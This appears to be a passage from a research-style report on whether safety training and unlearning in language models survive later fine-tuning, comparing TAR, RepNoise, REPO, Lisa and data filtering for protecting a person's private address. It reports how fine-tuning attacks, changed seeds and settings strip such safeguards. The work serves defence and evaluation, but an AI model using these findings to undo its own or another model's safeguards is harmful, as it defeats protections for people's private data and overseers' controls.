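In the biology experiment, Llama-3-8B answered 70.5 percent of questions correctly before any safeguard and 28.1 percent after TAR. The TAR model averaged 35.2 percent across 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 64.9 percent for a model trained with RMU, an earlier unlearning method. TAR was less consistent against fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of parameters, which is a concern for a company that uses low-rank adapters.

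The version for refusals is more relevant to private information because it uses the DPO loss as its safety loss, but its results were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary refusal-trained model. This small improvement came with a large drop in conversation score, from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale.

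### When researchers repeated the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR's biology model and RepNoise, which pushes a model's representations of harmful answers towards random noise. They reran the original attack on RepNoise with the same model, code and settings, but shuffled the training examples. At two of the learning rates, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. TAR's protection could also fail when they changed only the random seed.

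They also got different results when they changed the training software, the fine-tuning settings or the prompt template. Their criticism therefore applies to the reported evidence as well as the two defences. A high average score, or one run in which a defence held, doesn't show that an attacker would fail after a few more attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues later found similar variation in RepNoise. After 20 passes of harmful training, its rates of harmful answers were 16, 44 and 37 percent under three seeds. BECON's rates were between 25 and 27 percent, so part of its advantage in that test was that its results varied less.

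Qi and colleagues distinguish this worst-case security problem from average-case safety, where an ordinary user might remove a safeguard by accident. Lindqvist's company mainly faces the second problem, but it would face both if it published the weights. A defence that a determined attacker can defeat might still reduce accidental damage from training on bookkeeping data, but this would need to be tested separately.

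### Erasing differences inside the model

DPO changes the relative probabilities of two answers and can leave much of the model's internal activity intact. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, use the same kind of preference pairs to change that activity directly. Their method, REPO, trains a small classifier to tell from the hidden vector at each token whether the text is a toxic or a non-toxic continuation. It also trains the language model to make the classifier fail:

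$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(\theta,\phi)$$

Here φ stands for the classifier's weights. For a fixed language model, the inner maximum makes the classifier as accurate as possible. Training then changes the language model's hidden vectors to raise the classifier's loss, while the retain term keeps the language model's predictions on non-toxic text close to the original model's. If both continuations led to identical vectors just before the output layer, the next-token probabilities would also be identical.

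Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested whether further training made detoxified versions of GPT-2 Medium and Gemma 2B produce toxic language again. In one test they trained the models on ten toxic examples, and in the other on 1,000 non-toxic examples from the data the models were meant to retain. The table gives average toxicity scores on a separate set of prompts. Before detoxification, the scores were 0.513 for GPT-2 and 0.486 for Gemma.

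| Model and method | After detoxification | After toxic examples | After non-toxic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 |
| GPT-2, REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 |
| Gemma, DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Gemma, REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 |

The last column is the most useful for Lindqvist's case because it shows how DPO-trained models respond to an update on harmless data. The update reversed less than 5 percent of DPO's improvement in GPT-2 but about a quarter of it in Gemma. It reversed less than 1 percent of REPO's improvement in either model. The harmless texts came from the same dataset as the detoxification examples, so bookkeeping questions might have a different effect.

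The word "erasure" is still too strong, because a small classifier may fail to find information that a better one could recover. In GPT-2, removing the average change that REPO had made to the hidden vectors raised toxicity from 0.206 to 0.308, so some of the old behaviour remained available. Doing the same in Gemma had almost no effect.

Private information also needs a different choice of pairs. A classifier that compares an address with a refusal could learn to recognise addresses in general, and training against it might damage the model's ability to give a town hall's public address. Pairing Lindqvist's real address with several invented ones would avoid this problem. If the training worked, her address would no longer stand out from the invented ones, which is close to the definition of removal. None of the experiments described here tested this version.

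### Protecting refusals during the update

The company can also change the bookkeeping update itself. Lisa, a method that Nguyen and colleagues include for comparison, alternates between the new task and examples of safe answers. It also penalises large movements of the weights between these stages. A typical penalty is

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{previous}}\rVert^2$$

where μ sets its strength.

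In training on 1,000 mathematics problems with no harmful examples, Lisa reduced the rate of harmful answers from 2.05 to 0.95 percent. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, it reduced the rate from 23.9 to 5.9 percent. The benefit depended on the model and the task. The rate fell only from 40.8 to 34.7 percent when Gemma-2-9B was trained on film reviews with the same share of harmful examples.

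For private information, the safe examples should include both refusals and contrast cases in which the model should answer. Supervised refusals are more practical than DPO pairs here because they can name Lindqvist without containing her address. Adding more safe examples won't necessarily solve the problem. In the earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,000 safety examples worked no better than 250.

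Lisa combines mixed data with a limit on how far the weights can move, so these results don't show how much either contributes. A distance limit also treats all weights alike. Moving a million weights by 0.001 each gives the same total distance as moving one weight by 1, but the two changes may affect a refusal in completely different ways. Keeping the distance short is not enough, since a small edit to GPT-2 restored toxic language after DPO. The company could instead penalise changes in the model's answers to a fixed set of privacy requests, though this would protect only the kinds of request in the set.

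### Repeating the training afterwards

Another option is to run the privacy training again after every update. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* gives evidence that DPO can restore refusals, but for general safety rather than private information. Each repair also takes time and compute, and it changes the model's weights, so the model needs testing again afterward.

Restoring the old refusal rate may not restore the old level of privacy. In the earlier example, where an update raised recall from 10 to 40 percent, the model would have to refuse 98.75 percent of requests, up from 95 percent, to bring disclosure back to 0.5 percent. The company therefore needs to know how much recall has changed before deciding how much more refusal training to do.

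### Leaving private data out from the start

If the training data never contained Lindqvist's address, the model cannot recall it from that data, even if a bookkeeping update weakens its refusals. The model could still guess the address, read it in a prompt or learn it from new data.

*Deep Ignorance* applies this idea to hazardous knowledge by filtering the pretraining data to make open models harder to tamper with. Its tests included 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that those steps cost only about $200. The essay adds that nobody knows how such resistance changes as models grow. The low cost is a serious objection when an attacker has suitable training texts, because fine-tuning on them can teach the model the hazardous subject that was filtered out. But fine-tuning on bookkeeping questions,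 however many there are, can't teach the model an address that they don't contain.

The argument for filtering is therefore stronger for private strings than for broad subjects. Replacing one email address with a placeholder should also reduce the model's general ability less than deleting most texts about a branch of biology. Finding every copy is difficult, however. The choir's page might write the address normally while an old concert programme spells out "at" and "dot", and if a detector misses the second version, the address stays in the training data and the model can still memorise it.

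If the address entered during fine-tuning, the company can return to the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, using cleaned data. In PrivacyMind, this kind of cleaning reduced leakage much more than DPO did, but it also made the answers somewhat worse. The experiment did not test whether the protection would last through a later update.

### Costs, and how far the evidence transfers

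The table compares the methods that researchers tested against further training. Nguyen and colleagues measured the running times and memory use on a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Added cost | Effect on other abilities | Updates tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with SAM | An extra gradient calculation per step | General knowledge 0.42, against 0.44 for plain NPO | 20 to 60 forgotten texts, or 60 unrelated examples |
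| BECON | 5.7 hours and 60 GB of GPU memory | General knowledge fell from 45.7 to 45.1 percent, easy science questions from 76.3 to 71.7 | Relearning, harmful data, and tasks with or without harmful examples |
| TAR | 2.7 hours and 78 GB | Accuracy on retained subjects fell by 10.6 points on average | Up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, usually 500 steps each |
| REPO | A small classifier during training | General knowledge 0.422, against 0.418 originally | 10 toxic or 1,000 non-toxic examples |
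| Lisa | Safe examples in every update | Mathematics accuracy 10.0 percent, against 12.2 with ordinary training | 1,000 task examples, up to a quarter of them harmful |

None of these tests measured the disclosure of personal data. Hazardous knowledge consists of many related facts, so training on a few forgotten texts can help a model reconstruct others. But training on other people's addresses can't normally reveal Lindqvist's, unless the addresses follow a shared pattern. If the model gave her address again after such training but did not give matched decoys, that would be strong evidence that its weights had retained the address.

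The biology test is also multiple-choice, whereas a model responding to a request for an address has to produce the whole string. A model might pick Lindqvist's address from four options but fail to write it unaided. A multiple-choice test can therefore detect remaining knowledge that ordinary users would not obtain, but it doesn't measure how often a model would disclose an address.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) treats memorised PII as a separate threat. It finds that none of the three families of methods it surveys achieves true forgetting, which would make the model equivalent to one retrained without the forgotten data. But it sets a lower minimum standard for PII than for hazardous knowledge, requiring only that training weaken the model's internal representation of the information. Meeting that standard might be enough to protect against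 ordinary questions, but the company could not use it to claim that it had removed Lindqvist's address. If a few steps of training could strengthen the representation again, the company would still have to control every later update.
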